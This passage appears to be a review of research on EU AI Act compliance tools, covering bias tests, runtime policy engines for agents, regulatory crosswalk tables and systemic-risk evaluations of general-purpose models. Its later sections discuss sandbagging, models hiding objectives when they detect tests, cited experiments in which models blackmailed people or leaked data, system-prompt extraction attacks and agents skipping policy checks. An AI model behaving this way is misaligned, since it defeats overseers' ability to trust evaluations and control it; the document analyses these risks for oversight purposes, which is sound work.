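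*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines the same vagueness in the Act's accuracy requirement. They argue that setting a threshold is the last of four choices, and that nobody can assess it without knowing the other three: which metrics the provider used, how it weighed them, and what data it tested on. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. If two moles in 1,000 are melanomas, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is 99.8% accurate but misses every melanoma.

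Even a better metric requires a value judgement, because someone must decide how many unnecessary examinations are worth one melanoma found in time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all high-risk uses. They expect the European standards to prescribe a procedure and leave the final judgement to the authorities. If they are right, Paul and Nandy's floor is unlikely to come from a harmonised standard.

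### From "possible biases" to eight features

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. For a model that accepts or rejects loan applications, a tester can compare error rates between groups. That comparison would miss bias in a chatbot that encourages one customer to invest and warns another against it, because both answers might be factually correct.

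Paul and Nandy test for this by changing one detail in a prompt. For instance, the tester asks for advice on a €5,000 car loan as a 24-year-old customer, then as a 61-year-old, with every other word the same. The tester repeats this with many questions and also varies income, region or nationality, and implied gender. Software then scores each answer on eight features.

| Feature | How the software measures it |
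|---|---|
| Tone of the recommendation | How positive or negative the advice sounds |
| Framing of risk | Words of caution compared with words of opportunity |
| Certainty | Frequency of words such as "may" and "perhaps" |
| Strength of the recommendation | Number of direct instructions |
| Reading level | School grade needed to read the text |
| Density of claims | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
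| Qualifications | Frequency of disclaimers and refusals |
| Use of numbers | How many explicit figures the answer gives |

For each feature, a statistical test checks whether the scores differ between the groups by more than chance would explain. If the tests were independent, running eight at the 5% level would flag at least one feature in about a third of unbiased systems (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Paul and Nandy therefore apply Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the eight p-values with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on. The system passes only if no feature shows a significant difference.

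This rule favours a provider that uses few test prompts. With ten prompts per group, even a large difference may not be statistically significant, while with 100,000 a trivial one will be. The pipeline also records the size of each difference, so a better rule would set a maximum difference and require enough prompts to show that the system stays below it.

A chatbot would also fail the check for giving more cautious advice about borrowing to a customer with a low income, although that difference is probably justified. The check would miss other differences that are unfair. If the chatbot advised the younger customer to accept a loan at 6% and the older one to accept 9%, each answer would contain one figure, and the two could score the same on all eight features.

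The prompts have a practical advantage because the customers in them are invented. Under the new Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A firm can try such prompts before it asks real customers about their ethnic origin. However, Article 10 concerns data sets, and the prompts test only answers. If the answers differ, the firm still has to find out whether the training data, the document index or something else caused the difference.

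### Two systems and one manual audit

Paul and Nandy tested the pipeline on two systems in commercial use. One is an advisory chatbot that searches 84,000 documents and answers 12,000 queries a day. They classify the chatbot as high-risk under the Annex III entry on creditworthiness, though their description does not show that it assesses anyone's credit. The other system writes 3,500 marketing texts a day and is not high-risk.

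A team of legal and engineering experts also audited both systems by hand. It confirmed eight problems in the chatbot and four in the text generator, and the pipeline found all twelve. Among the chatbot's problems were:

- Over six weeks, rebuilds of the document index had raised the rate of false answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions.
- A third of the 42,000 examples used for further training came from a contractor with no documented quality process.
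- The answers to 500 test queries differed significantly between demographic groups on three of the eight features, most strongly in the framing of risk and the strength of the recommendation.
- The risk register listed 14 risks, but none concerned the chatbot's new ability to reason through regulations in several steps.

The text generator's filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful texts, but let through 34% of 150 claims that were technically true and still misleading.

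The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours and the pipeline took 18, or 75% less. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the pipeline had flagged. Paul and Nandy give no hours for the text generator, and do not say whether the 18 hours include writing the criteria, choosing the thresholds and preparing the test questions. A firm that releases weekly could spread that work over many audits, while one that releases once a year might save little time.

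Twelve problems is a small sample. Even if they were randomly selected from all those that a manual audit might find, catching all twelve would rule out only miss rates above about 22%, at 95% confidence. They came from two systems, which makes them less informative than a random selection. Paul and Nandy do not report how many people did the manual audit, what qualifications they had or whether they worked independently of whoever wrote the criteria. They also do not report how many alarms the reviewers dismissed, which matters because a tool could find every problem by flagging everything.

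The earlier abstract compared the pipeline with model cards and similar documentation, which had flagged none of the twelve problems. Reviewers objected that such documents describe a system but do not check it, and Paul and Nandy agreed and changed the comparison.

A manual audit is a fairer comparison, but a different team of experts might have found different problems. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked lawyers, law graduates and law students to rate 120 excerpts from invented technical files. Three people rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for compliance with one article of the AI Act. Their agreement was moderate (0.651, where 1 is perfect), and they disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15. One excerpt on credit scoring got a 1 and two 5s under Article 9.

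Marino and colleagues also gave the excerpts to ten language models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, while o3 mini was more lenient than the median on 54% of the excerpts. Stronger models have appeared since then, but even a model that always matched the median would still reproduce one side of a disagreement among experts.

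Paul and Nandy describe three of their twelve findings as violations that would trigger penalties. Two of these, under Articles 9 and 14, cannot trigger penalties before December 2027. The third is the text generator's failure to mark its output as AI-generated. That duty has applied since August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December that year to comply. The other three findings about the text generator may be good reasons to fix it, but they cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which do not apply to it because it is not high-risk.

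### What a declared number lets an auditor check

Paul and Nandy's central claim is that a provider makes its compliance auditable by declaring each threshold and its source, instead of leaving the choice in a script or an auditor's head. This is partly right, because an auditor can then see what the threshold was, where it came from and whether the system met it. If the file's history shows that the threshold was set before the test, the provider has good evidence for that part of Article 9. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Act also requires providers to list their accuracy metrics and justify them in the technical file. The pipeline's records would help with that, and would also document an organisation's risk tolerance under NIST's framework.

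However, the Act also requires the level to be appropriate, which the records cannot show. The provider chose the baseline, the tolerance and the attacks, and no authority has accepted any of them. The provider could declare a threshold of 60% as openly as one of 95%. Paul and Nandy report that the pipeline covers "43/43" of the criteria that they themselves wrote for Articles 8 to 15.

Paul and Nandy's own evaluation does not fully follow the principle. In a test with 200 attacks, 23% made the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions and 8% made it give advice it should not give. They report that both results failed the threshold, but they do not publish the threshold, the baseline, the tolerance or the floor. The firm had never tested the chatbot against attacks before, so it is unclear what baseline it could have claimed.

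A declared number can also leave the important choice unstated. The firm's staff checked 50 of the 12,000 answers the chatbot gave each day. The human oversight criterion required a sample large enough to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, and Paul and Nandy report that 50 was far too few. If "detect" means having a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, then 59 answers are enough and the firm was close. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the firm needed about 385. The paper does not specify the formula, and both readings fit the declared numbers.

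Labels can also create false precision. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file of rules for AI agents, with software that checks whether the file is complete. The software requires at least one threshold that causes automatic failure, and at least one reference each to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. A file that cited the wrong article would pass this check. Paul and Nandy's records also carry article numbers, and an auditor should read those as the author's opinion about which duty a test serves.

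The pipeline can check some duties only through substitutes. Article 9 requires providers to identify reasonably foreseeable misuse, which might include landlords asking the loan company's chatbot whether particular tenants can afford their rent. The pipeline can confirm that the risk register exists and that the attack tests ran, but a person has to think of this misuse and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The eight features of the text would not capture the effect on tenants' rights either. Paul and Nandy accept that the features will miss some biases. They also leave out the provider's organisational duties and assume that someone has already decided whether the system is high-risk.

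Paul and Nandy reply to such objections that hidden choices are worse. A critic has little to dispute when an expert signs a report stating that robustness is "appropriate". If the provider instead declares a tolerance of three points, a critic can argue for one point, and the provider can make that change in a single line. Paul and Nandy hope that a pass recorded in this way "invites scrutiny rather than foreclosing it". This is a good argument for declaring the numbers, which an authority investigating years later would certainly prefer to a signature. The argument is weaker before sale, because under internal control nobody outside the company has to look at the numbers.

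A pass may also discourage the company's own staff from looking further. Paul and Nandy name misplaced confidence as the main risk of their method. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about simpler tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They examined 12 publicly available tools, including one from the European Commission, and ran six invented cases through the eight that rely on questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The tools covered risk classification fairly consistently but were weaker on data governance, robustness and cybersecurity. Many reports repeated the law's wording without naming who should do what.

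Tao and colleagues conclude that these tools are useful only for early orientation and may create a false sense of compliance, although they did not study how users reacted to the reports. Paul and Nandy's pipeline is much more specific, since each criterion specifies a test and a result, and the pipeline records every run. If the company keeps the records of failed runs as well as passes, an authority can count how many attempts a version needed before release.

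## Rules enforced while an agent runs, and the tables that map them to law

Tests before release examine a finished version, but an AI agent chooses its steps only when it gets a task. It may read a customer's file, search the web and send an email in an order that nobody tested. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) therefore proposes software that evaluates each action just before the agent takes it, considering the steps already taken. The paper contains no experiments, and all three authors have ties to Kyvvu, a company developing such a product.

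### How a rule judges the next step

Suppose the loan company uses an agent to gather documents for credit decisions. The agent may email outside valuers and read applicants' bank statements, which the company labels confidential. Once the agent has read a bank statement, the company wants a person to approve any email the agent sends outside the company.

Ordinary access control can't express this rule, because it allows or forbids a type of action regardless of what came before. An instruction in the agent's prompt can state the rule, but the agent may ignore it.

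Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent with its registered details, P is the path so far (each completed step with its type, input and output), and s\* is the proposed action. Σ holds facts about the organisation's other agents. The result is the probability that taking s\* would break the policy, and for most rules it is simply 0 or 1. The company's rule, which combines two of the paper's examples, is:

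- π = 1 if s\* sends an email outside, P contains a confidential read, and nobody has approved s\*
- π = 0 otherwise

A program called the policy engine applies the rule before each step.

| Step | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up public house prices | 0, so the action runs |
| 2 | Email a valuer | 0, because the agent has read nothing confidential |
| 3 | Read the applicant's bank statements | 0, and the engine notes the confidential read |
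| 4 | Email the same valuer | 1, so the engine holds the email until a person decides |

The engine needs only a few stored values, such as the highest confidentiality label so far, and doesn't have to reread the whole path each time. The function must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor with the recorded inputs and the rule version can recompute every verdict.

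Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a looser approval rule that is satisfied by any approval step in the path. Approving one email would then clear all later ones, even if the agent had read new confidential files in between. The company's version ties each approval to a particular email, much as the law firm's grants specify a recipient and an attachment.

Σ matters when agents work together. In a bank, one agent might read about a pending merger and then hand a task to another agent that trades shares. Each could stay within its own permissions while the bank broke its rule on keeping the two activities apart, and an engine that watches only one agent would miss the violation.

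Some rules return scores between 0 and 1. For instance, one rule against leaks divides the highest confidentiality label the agent has read by the maximum label, so a file labelled 3 out of 5 gives an outside email a score of 0.6. The engine then combines the scores of all the rules:

v = 1 − Πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)

This is the probability of breaking at least one rule only if the scores are real probabilities and the rules are independent. Neither is likely, since Kyvvu's product treats the scores as measures of severity and the same bank statement may trigger several rules. Twenty rules that each return 0.05 would give a combined score of 0.64, which might block an action that no single rule would have blocked. Yes-or-no rules avoid the problem because v is 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 otherwise.

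### What the checkpoint guarantees

A yes-or-no rule guarantees only that no listed action passing through the checkpoint goes ahead while the rule returns 1. This protects the applicant only if the company has labelled the bank statements correctly, the engine's records are up to date, and the agent stops when the engine fails. Kaptein and colleagues call stopping the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees.

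The guarantee does not cover an action that reaches the outside world without passing through the engine. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, where every action has to pass through the engine, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine itself and could skip the call. They write that in Kyvvu's product "agents call the engine before each step", which does not establish whether an agent could skip the call. Before relying on any of the rules, a buyer should ask for evidence of whether it could.

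*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for robots, that no command reaches the robot without passing two checks. The proof is short because the design has only one channel from the agent to the robot, and anyone who builds a real robot would have to show that it has only one channel too. The guarantee does not ensure that the checks judge each command correctly. In a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base, every action that ran had passed both checks, but the checks let through 17 of 507 unauthorised actions.

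Their software also checks for violations while an action is under way. It detected 61.3% of violations overall, but only 24.8% of those in which a person came too close. These figures are weak evidence of how well it would work on real robots, because Qin and colleagues set the probabilities that the simulated monitor would notice a violation. Those probabilities averaged about 60%, and when the researchers raised them all to 100%, the monitor detected 96.4% of violations.

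Rules that depend on what a text means are also hard to enforce. The engine can check whether the agent has opened a confidential file and whether an email is going outside the company, but it can't reliably tell whether the email reveals the applicant's income. The company's rule therefore holds every outside email after the agent has opened a confidential file, even one that only moves an appointment. Kaptein and colleagues recommend at first only logging a new rule's decisions, without enforcing them, so that the company can see how much legitimate work the rule would interrupt.

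### Six papers and what they claim

Both papers also map their software to the AI Act, as do several others on similar systems. In *AAGATE*, Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025) describe the software of that name as a governance platform aligned with NIST's framework. It sends every outside action through one gateway and can cut an agent off from the network. Their table pairs the platform's features with NIST's functions, articles of the AI Act and clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

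*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes three gates at each stage of a model's life: one for measured performance, one for legal and procedural checks, and one for carbon and water budgets. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) describes a tool that records what coding agents do but never intervenes. Khan and K S estimate that, across 45 real working sessions, 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. AIREP, Abak's format for evidence about AI decisions, has no table mapping it to the NIST framework or the EU AI Act, but Abak comments on both.

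| Source | How it describes the link to the rules |
|---|---|
| Kaptein and colleagues | A requirement of Article 9 "is satisfied by the deterministic policy functions and the versioned audit trail"; a person's override is "precisely the 'meaningful human oversight' the Act envisions" |
| Huang and colleagues | Recording rule changes and serious incidents in a ledger "meets NIST AI RMF Govern duties" and "supports Article-12 logging duties" |
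| Qin and colleagues | The design's properties "align with regulatory expectations by construction" |
| Catapang | "alignment at the level of control purpose rather than article-by-article compliance" |
| Khan and K S | "indicative mapping, not legal advice" |
| Abak | The evidence "does not by itself establish compliance with either framework" |

In the terms used earlier, Kaptein and colleagues claim that their software discharges a duty, while Abak claims only that the evidence is relevant. Some of the stronger claims are qualified. Qin and colleagues add that compliance also depends on the quality of the rules, on validation and on the organisation's own processes. Kaptein and colleagues concede that their framework cannot supply the calibration needed to make compliance claims credible. Sales material that copies only the mapping will omit both qualifications.

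Cautious wording does not make the individual rows accurate, so each has to be checked against the law and against the software.

### Wrong provisions and altered wording

Qin and colleagues write that the AI Act classifies autonomous systems in physical environments as high-risk under "Annex III, Category 1", but that entry covers biometrics. Annex III does not list robots as such, so a robot can fall under it only through a listed use, such as identifying people in a crowd.

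Most robots are more likely to be high-risk through the product laws in Annex I, but since the July 2026 amendment, the AI Act largely does not apply directly to machinery. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, a notice from a British association for technology law, the European Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. Articles 9 to 15, from which Qin and colleagues take all the rows of their mapping, would therefore not apply directly to a typical industrial robot.

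The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under Recital 7 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI built into a regulated product has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An agent that plans a warehouse robot's deliveries might not meet that definition, but a monitor that stops the robot when someone comes close has that purpose. The governance software could therefore be the safety component if it counts as AI, though a set of fixed rules probably does not.

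Kaptein and colleagues correctly cite Article 12 on logging, but they write that high-risk systems must generate logs "to the extent this is technically feasible". The European Commission's online text of the article has no such limit. Under the paper's wording, a provider whose agent relies on an outside service that exposes no logs could argue that logging was not feasible, whereas under the Act it would have to record the events another way or use a different service. The Act does contain a feasibility limit in Article 9, but it applies to reducing risks through design.

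They also describe Article 9 as requiring risk management to be "documented and repeatable". The article requires documentation, regular review and updating, but does not mention repeatability. Being able to recompute an old verdict is useful to an auditor, but it does not show that the rule behind the verdict is a good one.

Similarly, Kaptein and colleagues discuss technical documentation under Articles 13 and 16 and write that the audit log provides this documentation for the agent's operation. The main requirement is in Article 11, which obliges the provider to prepare the documentation before the system goes on the market. A log of what the agent did afterwards cannot replace that documentation, although it may help the provider keep it up to date.

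Huang and colleagues map AAGATE's gateway to Article 10 of the AI Act, on data governance. The gateway controls an agent's calls to outside services and databases, while Article 10 concerns the data sets used to train, validate and test a model. They also map a privacy impact assessment, which is a duty under EU data protection law, to Article 9 of the AI Act. The assessment might inform risk management under Article 9, but completing it does not show that this risk management is in place.

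### Features matched to a title

Some rows cite the right article but list a software feature that matches only the article's title. Huang and colleagues list AAGATE's kill switch under Article 14, on human oversight. One program raises an alarm and another cuts the agent's network access, and no person takes part. The switch may be a good safety measure, but Article 14 is about what people can understand and do. AAGATE also sends critical decisions to a person for review, which does belong in that row.

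A separate table in the paper, on responsibilities for governing the platform, makes "GOA" responsible for setting the kill switch's thresholds and the points at which a person must approve, while executives remain accountable. GOA is the paper's abbreviation for the program that operates the kill switch. Perhaps it refers here to the team that runs the program, but the table should make that clear.

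In the transparency row of their table, Qin and colleagues cite that anyone can inspect the rules and see which one led to each decision. Article 13 requires the system to be clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Knowing the rule tells a deployer why the software blocked a movement, but not why the agent proposed it or how often the agent is wrong.

Qin and colleagues' evidence for Article 14 is an experiment in which the software blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. A computer generated the approvals at random, so the experiment shows that the software enforces the approval requirement, but not that a person could make good approval decisions. They acknowledge this when they describe the experiment. In their table, they summarise the result as "100% block without override", but they probably meant "without approval", because the software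 blocked none of the requests when the override interface was removed.

Kaptein and colleagues make a similar leap in connecting one of their rules to Article 15. The rule requires a classification step before the agent handles personal data, which they offer as protection against malicious instructions hidden in a document. It checks that the step took place, but not whether the classification was correct. A record of the step is evidence that the provider took one precaution, but it doesn't show that the system is resilient against attempts to manipulate it, as Article 15 requires.

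They also overstate how easily Article 14 can be satisfied, writing that sending every action to a human reviewer would meet "the letter" of the article while defeating its purpose. It is doubtful that this would meet even the letter, because the article also covers reviewers' understanding of the system and their awareness of automation bias.

Khan and K S attach a legal caution to their table, but it also needs one about the software. Under Article 14, they list a display that separates an agent's claims from proof and alerts about contested claims, but elsewhere they state that the tool has no user interface yet. The prototype also records only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. The table labels one feature as planned but doesn't mention these limitations.

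### Who has the duty, and what software cannot take over

Kaptein and colleagues address their legal section to organisations that deploy agents, but the requirements they discuss fall on providers. The loan company is normally a deployer, which has fewer duties, if it buys an agent and puts a policy engine around it. If it builds the agent and puts it into service under its own name, it is the provider, and those requirements apply to it. Levy and Perl, and Paul and Nandy, also confuse the two roles, so a reader should check this in any such paper.

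Crediting software with an organisation's work is a harder mistake to spot, because the software usually does something useful. Kaptein and colleagues set a "risk budget" for all of an organisation's agents and describe continuous monitoring against it as a form of the risk management that Article 9 requires. But people have to identify and judge the risks, and the software only applies the resulting rules, so it has no rule for a risk that nobody foresaw.

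The budget is also incomplete because it counts only the score of each task's final step. Suppose the engine allows an outside email with a leak score of 0.6, and the agent then ends the task by saving an internal note. The leak rule gives the note a score of 0, so under the paper's definition the email adds nothing to the total. A company using the budget should count the riskiest step of each task, or every step.

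The same issue arises with NIST's Govern function, which covers an organisation's people and policies. AAGATE's ledger could show that someone changed a rule on 3 May, but not that a manager with the right authority had considered the consequences. Under the heading "Mathematically Verifiable Compliance", Huang and colleagues also describe hourly cryptographic proofs that the number of incidents is within a set limit, but these proofs cover only the incidents in the log.

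### What an honest table is good for

A crosswalk is useful as an index. An assessor examining human oversight can use one to find the relevant records quickly, and blank rows show the company which requirements it has not yet addressed. The official NIST crosswalks serve a similar purpose for people who work with two frameworks.

Of the five tables, Catapang's most carefully separates the law from the author's own proposals. It marks most of the energy and water checks as organisational policy that goes beyond the Act. One row places the carbon and water budget for data under risk management, but the Act's risk management article, Article 9, concerns health, safety and fundamental rights. The table uses short subject headings such as "human oversight; records" instead of article numbers. This makes wrong citations less likely, but a reader cannot look up the requirement or tell which part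 of it the check addresses.

A more useful table would cite the exact paragraph and give enough detail for someone to dispute the match. One row for the loan company's email rule might contain the following entries, with invented details.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Article 14(4)(d): the people overseeing the system can disregard, override or reverse its output |
| Who has the duty | The provider, for the design; under Article 26, the deployer assigns the people |
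| Feature | After a confidential read, the engine holds outside emails until a person approves or rejects them |
| Status | In use; the company tested it with 200 emails that the engine should have held, and it held all 200 |
| Records | The version of the rule, each held email, the decision, and when and by whom it was made |
| Strength | Evidence for this point only |
| Not covered | Emails sent by another route, mislabelled files, whether approvers understand what they read, and the rest of Article 14 |

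The last entry follows a good idea in AIREP, which requires every record to include a statement of what it covers and what it does not. Abak warns that these statements are only the producer's own assertions. They still make exaggeration easier to expose, because a vendor that has listed "emails sent by another route" as not covered cannot easily advertise that its product controls all of an agent's emails.

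A vendor knows its own product, so it can fill in the feature, its status and the records. It usually can't say which requirements apply or how strong the evidence is, because both depend on what the customer uses the agent for. The vendor should leave those entries to the provider of the finished system.

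## Evaluations of general-purpose models and claims about hidden objectives

A company that develops a large language model has its own duties under the AI Act, whatever its customers build with the model. For most general-purpose models, these duties concern documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also deal with systemic risks, which arise from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm. One such risk is that people lose control of a model. Evaluators therefore have to consider whether a model might pursue a goal that it hides during tests, and behavioural tests probably cannot rule this out.

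### What Article 55 and the Code require

According to *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), the main duties in Article 55 of the Act are that providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55 is brief, and the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document by independent experts.

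Under the Code, a provider first sets out in a safety framework how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The framework must cover four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. A hypothetical tier for cyberattacks is "finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a bank's payment system without human help".

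The provider may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors in its assessment. As under Article 9, the provider itself decides what level of risk is acceptable, even though it has a commercial interest in selling the product.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the list of specified risks for barely mentioning fundamental rights. Providers must still look for risks to those rights when they list further risks, but the Code does not guarantee that they will include any. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks.

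The evaluations must be at least state of the art, and others must be able to reproduce them. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, for instance by giving it the tools a criminal would give it. They must minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough to evaluate most systemic risks.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, and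 discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026.

The provider must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release. It can send the report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state what foreseeable conditions would make that justification fail. It must also include the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help the office check, for example, whether a model scored low on a hacking test because it lacked the skill or because it refused to answer.

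If a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm.

| Harm | Deadline after the provider learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

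The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### What signing the Code changes

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* states that signatories who follow the Code benefit from a presumption of conformity. The Code contradicts this in its first objective, which states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55.

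According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories can show compliance by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than under other methods. Providers that do not sign have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

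The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews (2026) reports that Meta is the main Western developer that has not signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list either. The safety chapter has no practical effect for many of the smaller signatories, because it is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

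### How much benchmarks cover

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, are the easiest evidence for a provider to produce. The Code lists 14 model capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk, such as evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, such as a tendency to make things up. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) tries to measure how well existing benchmarks cover these lists by having several language models sort benchmark questions into a taxonomy based on them.

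A count of this kind can reveal gaps. If no question in a collection concerns self-replication, the collection provides no direct evidence about it, whatever the model's score. But the number of questions is a poor measure of the quality of the evidence. One realistic exercise in which a model tries to copy itself to another server could reveal more about this ability than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about how servers work. The language models that sort the questions may also assign a question to a risk just because it mentions the subject, even if answering it requires no dangerous ability.

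*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* sorts existing safety benchmarks under the four specified risks and runs each item in three forms: the original question, a reworded version with the same intent, and a richer scenario in which the model acts as an agent. A model might refuse a direct request for malicious code but write the same code when the request is one step in a longer software task. Users can see which benchmark produced each part of a rating, which most leaderboards don't show.

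Poor benchmark coverage does not by itself put a provider in breach of the Code, which also lists red teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. NIST also warns that benchmarks often measure proxies, which is another reason to use several methods.

However, benchmarks matter for the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a model must score no higher than an approved reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. A model that hides an ability would score lower and so look more eligible for the exemption, which would remove the requirement for outside evaluators to test it.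 The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error here, but a provider that does not suspect sandbagging may make it too small.

### The audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that the problem is more fundamental than missing benchmarks. They consider evidence drawn only from a model's outputs or actions to be adequate for some claims but not for others.

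| Claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated bounds | Yes | No |
| The model has a particular capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

A single success proves that a capability is present, such as the ability to break into a particular test server. Failure on a hacking test is good evidence of inability if the model tried its best, but much weaker evidence if it might have been sandbagging. The table has no row for the absence of a dangerous capability, though providers often need to claim this because the Code defines its risk tiers in terms of capabilities. Elsewhere, Seth and Sankarapu treat "narrow capability bounds" as suitable for behavioural tests and "bounded catastrophic capability" as unsuitable, without explaining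 the boundary between them.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. The claim "our model does not deceive" can be fragile even if it rests on an accurate report that the model passed 5,000 deception tests.

The audit gap is the difference between the level of access implicit in the evidence a law or guideline accepts and the level independent evaluators can get. Seth and Sankarapu rank access on a five-level scale.

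| Level | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers to prompts |
| Outside-the-box | Documents about the model, such as a summary of its training data |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt |
| White-box | All the parameters, the training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Privileged access for a state body, backed by law |

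Seth and Sankarapu rate a law or guideline by the gap between the access its accepted evidence assumes and the access evaluators routinely get. For example, there is a gap if the evidence assumes grey-box access but evaluators routinely get only behavioural access. The rating is green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would need access that independent evaluators do not have at scale.

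### Two models with the same test record

Suppose two models each answer 10,000 test prompts harmlessly. One has no hidden objective, while the other would send confidential files to an outside address, but only when it judges that nobody is testing it. If its judgment is always correct, both models produce the same record. An evaluator who sees only the record must give both the same verdict, so no rule based on the record can reliably certify that a model has no hidden objective. Zhao and colleagues use the same form of argument to prove that nobody can establish from an agent's own log alone that the log is complete.

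The argument rules out proof but not all evidence, because a real model may slip. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model with one would get through the tests undetected with probability q. A model without one always passes. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden objective is

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9).

The probability falls to about 2% if q is 0.2, but stays at 10% if q is 1, in which case the tests were worthless for this purpose. These invented figures illustrate how the tests' value depends on how well a model can recognise them and control its behaviour.

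More tests help only if they give the model new chances to reveal the objective. Twenty independent tests, each with a 20% chance of exposing the objective, would all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). But if the model recognises all twenty by the same clue, such as an implausibly empty mailbox, they may be little more likely to expose the objective than a single test. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models from several developers blackmailed people or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions. The models also distinguished tests from real use, which makes a high q plausible for some models. The experiments also show that tests can catch bad behaviour, since the researchers observed the blackmail in a test.

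Seth and Sankarapu accept that the question is partly empirical. They would substantially revise their view if evaluators began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release with behavioural tests alone.

### Whether the law requires proof of absence

Seth and Sankarapu claim that governance frameworks increasingly require reviewable evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Article 55 requires evaluation and mitigation, but not this evidence. The Code requires the provider to "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations", not to rule it out. Seth and Sankarapu also cite Article 14, which requires that people be able to interpret a system's output correctly. That rule applies to high-risk systems, and someone can interpret a credit score correctly without proving anything about the model's goals.

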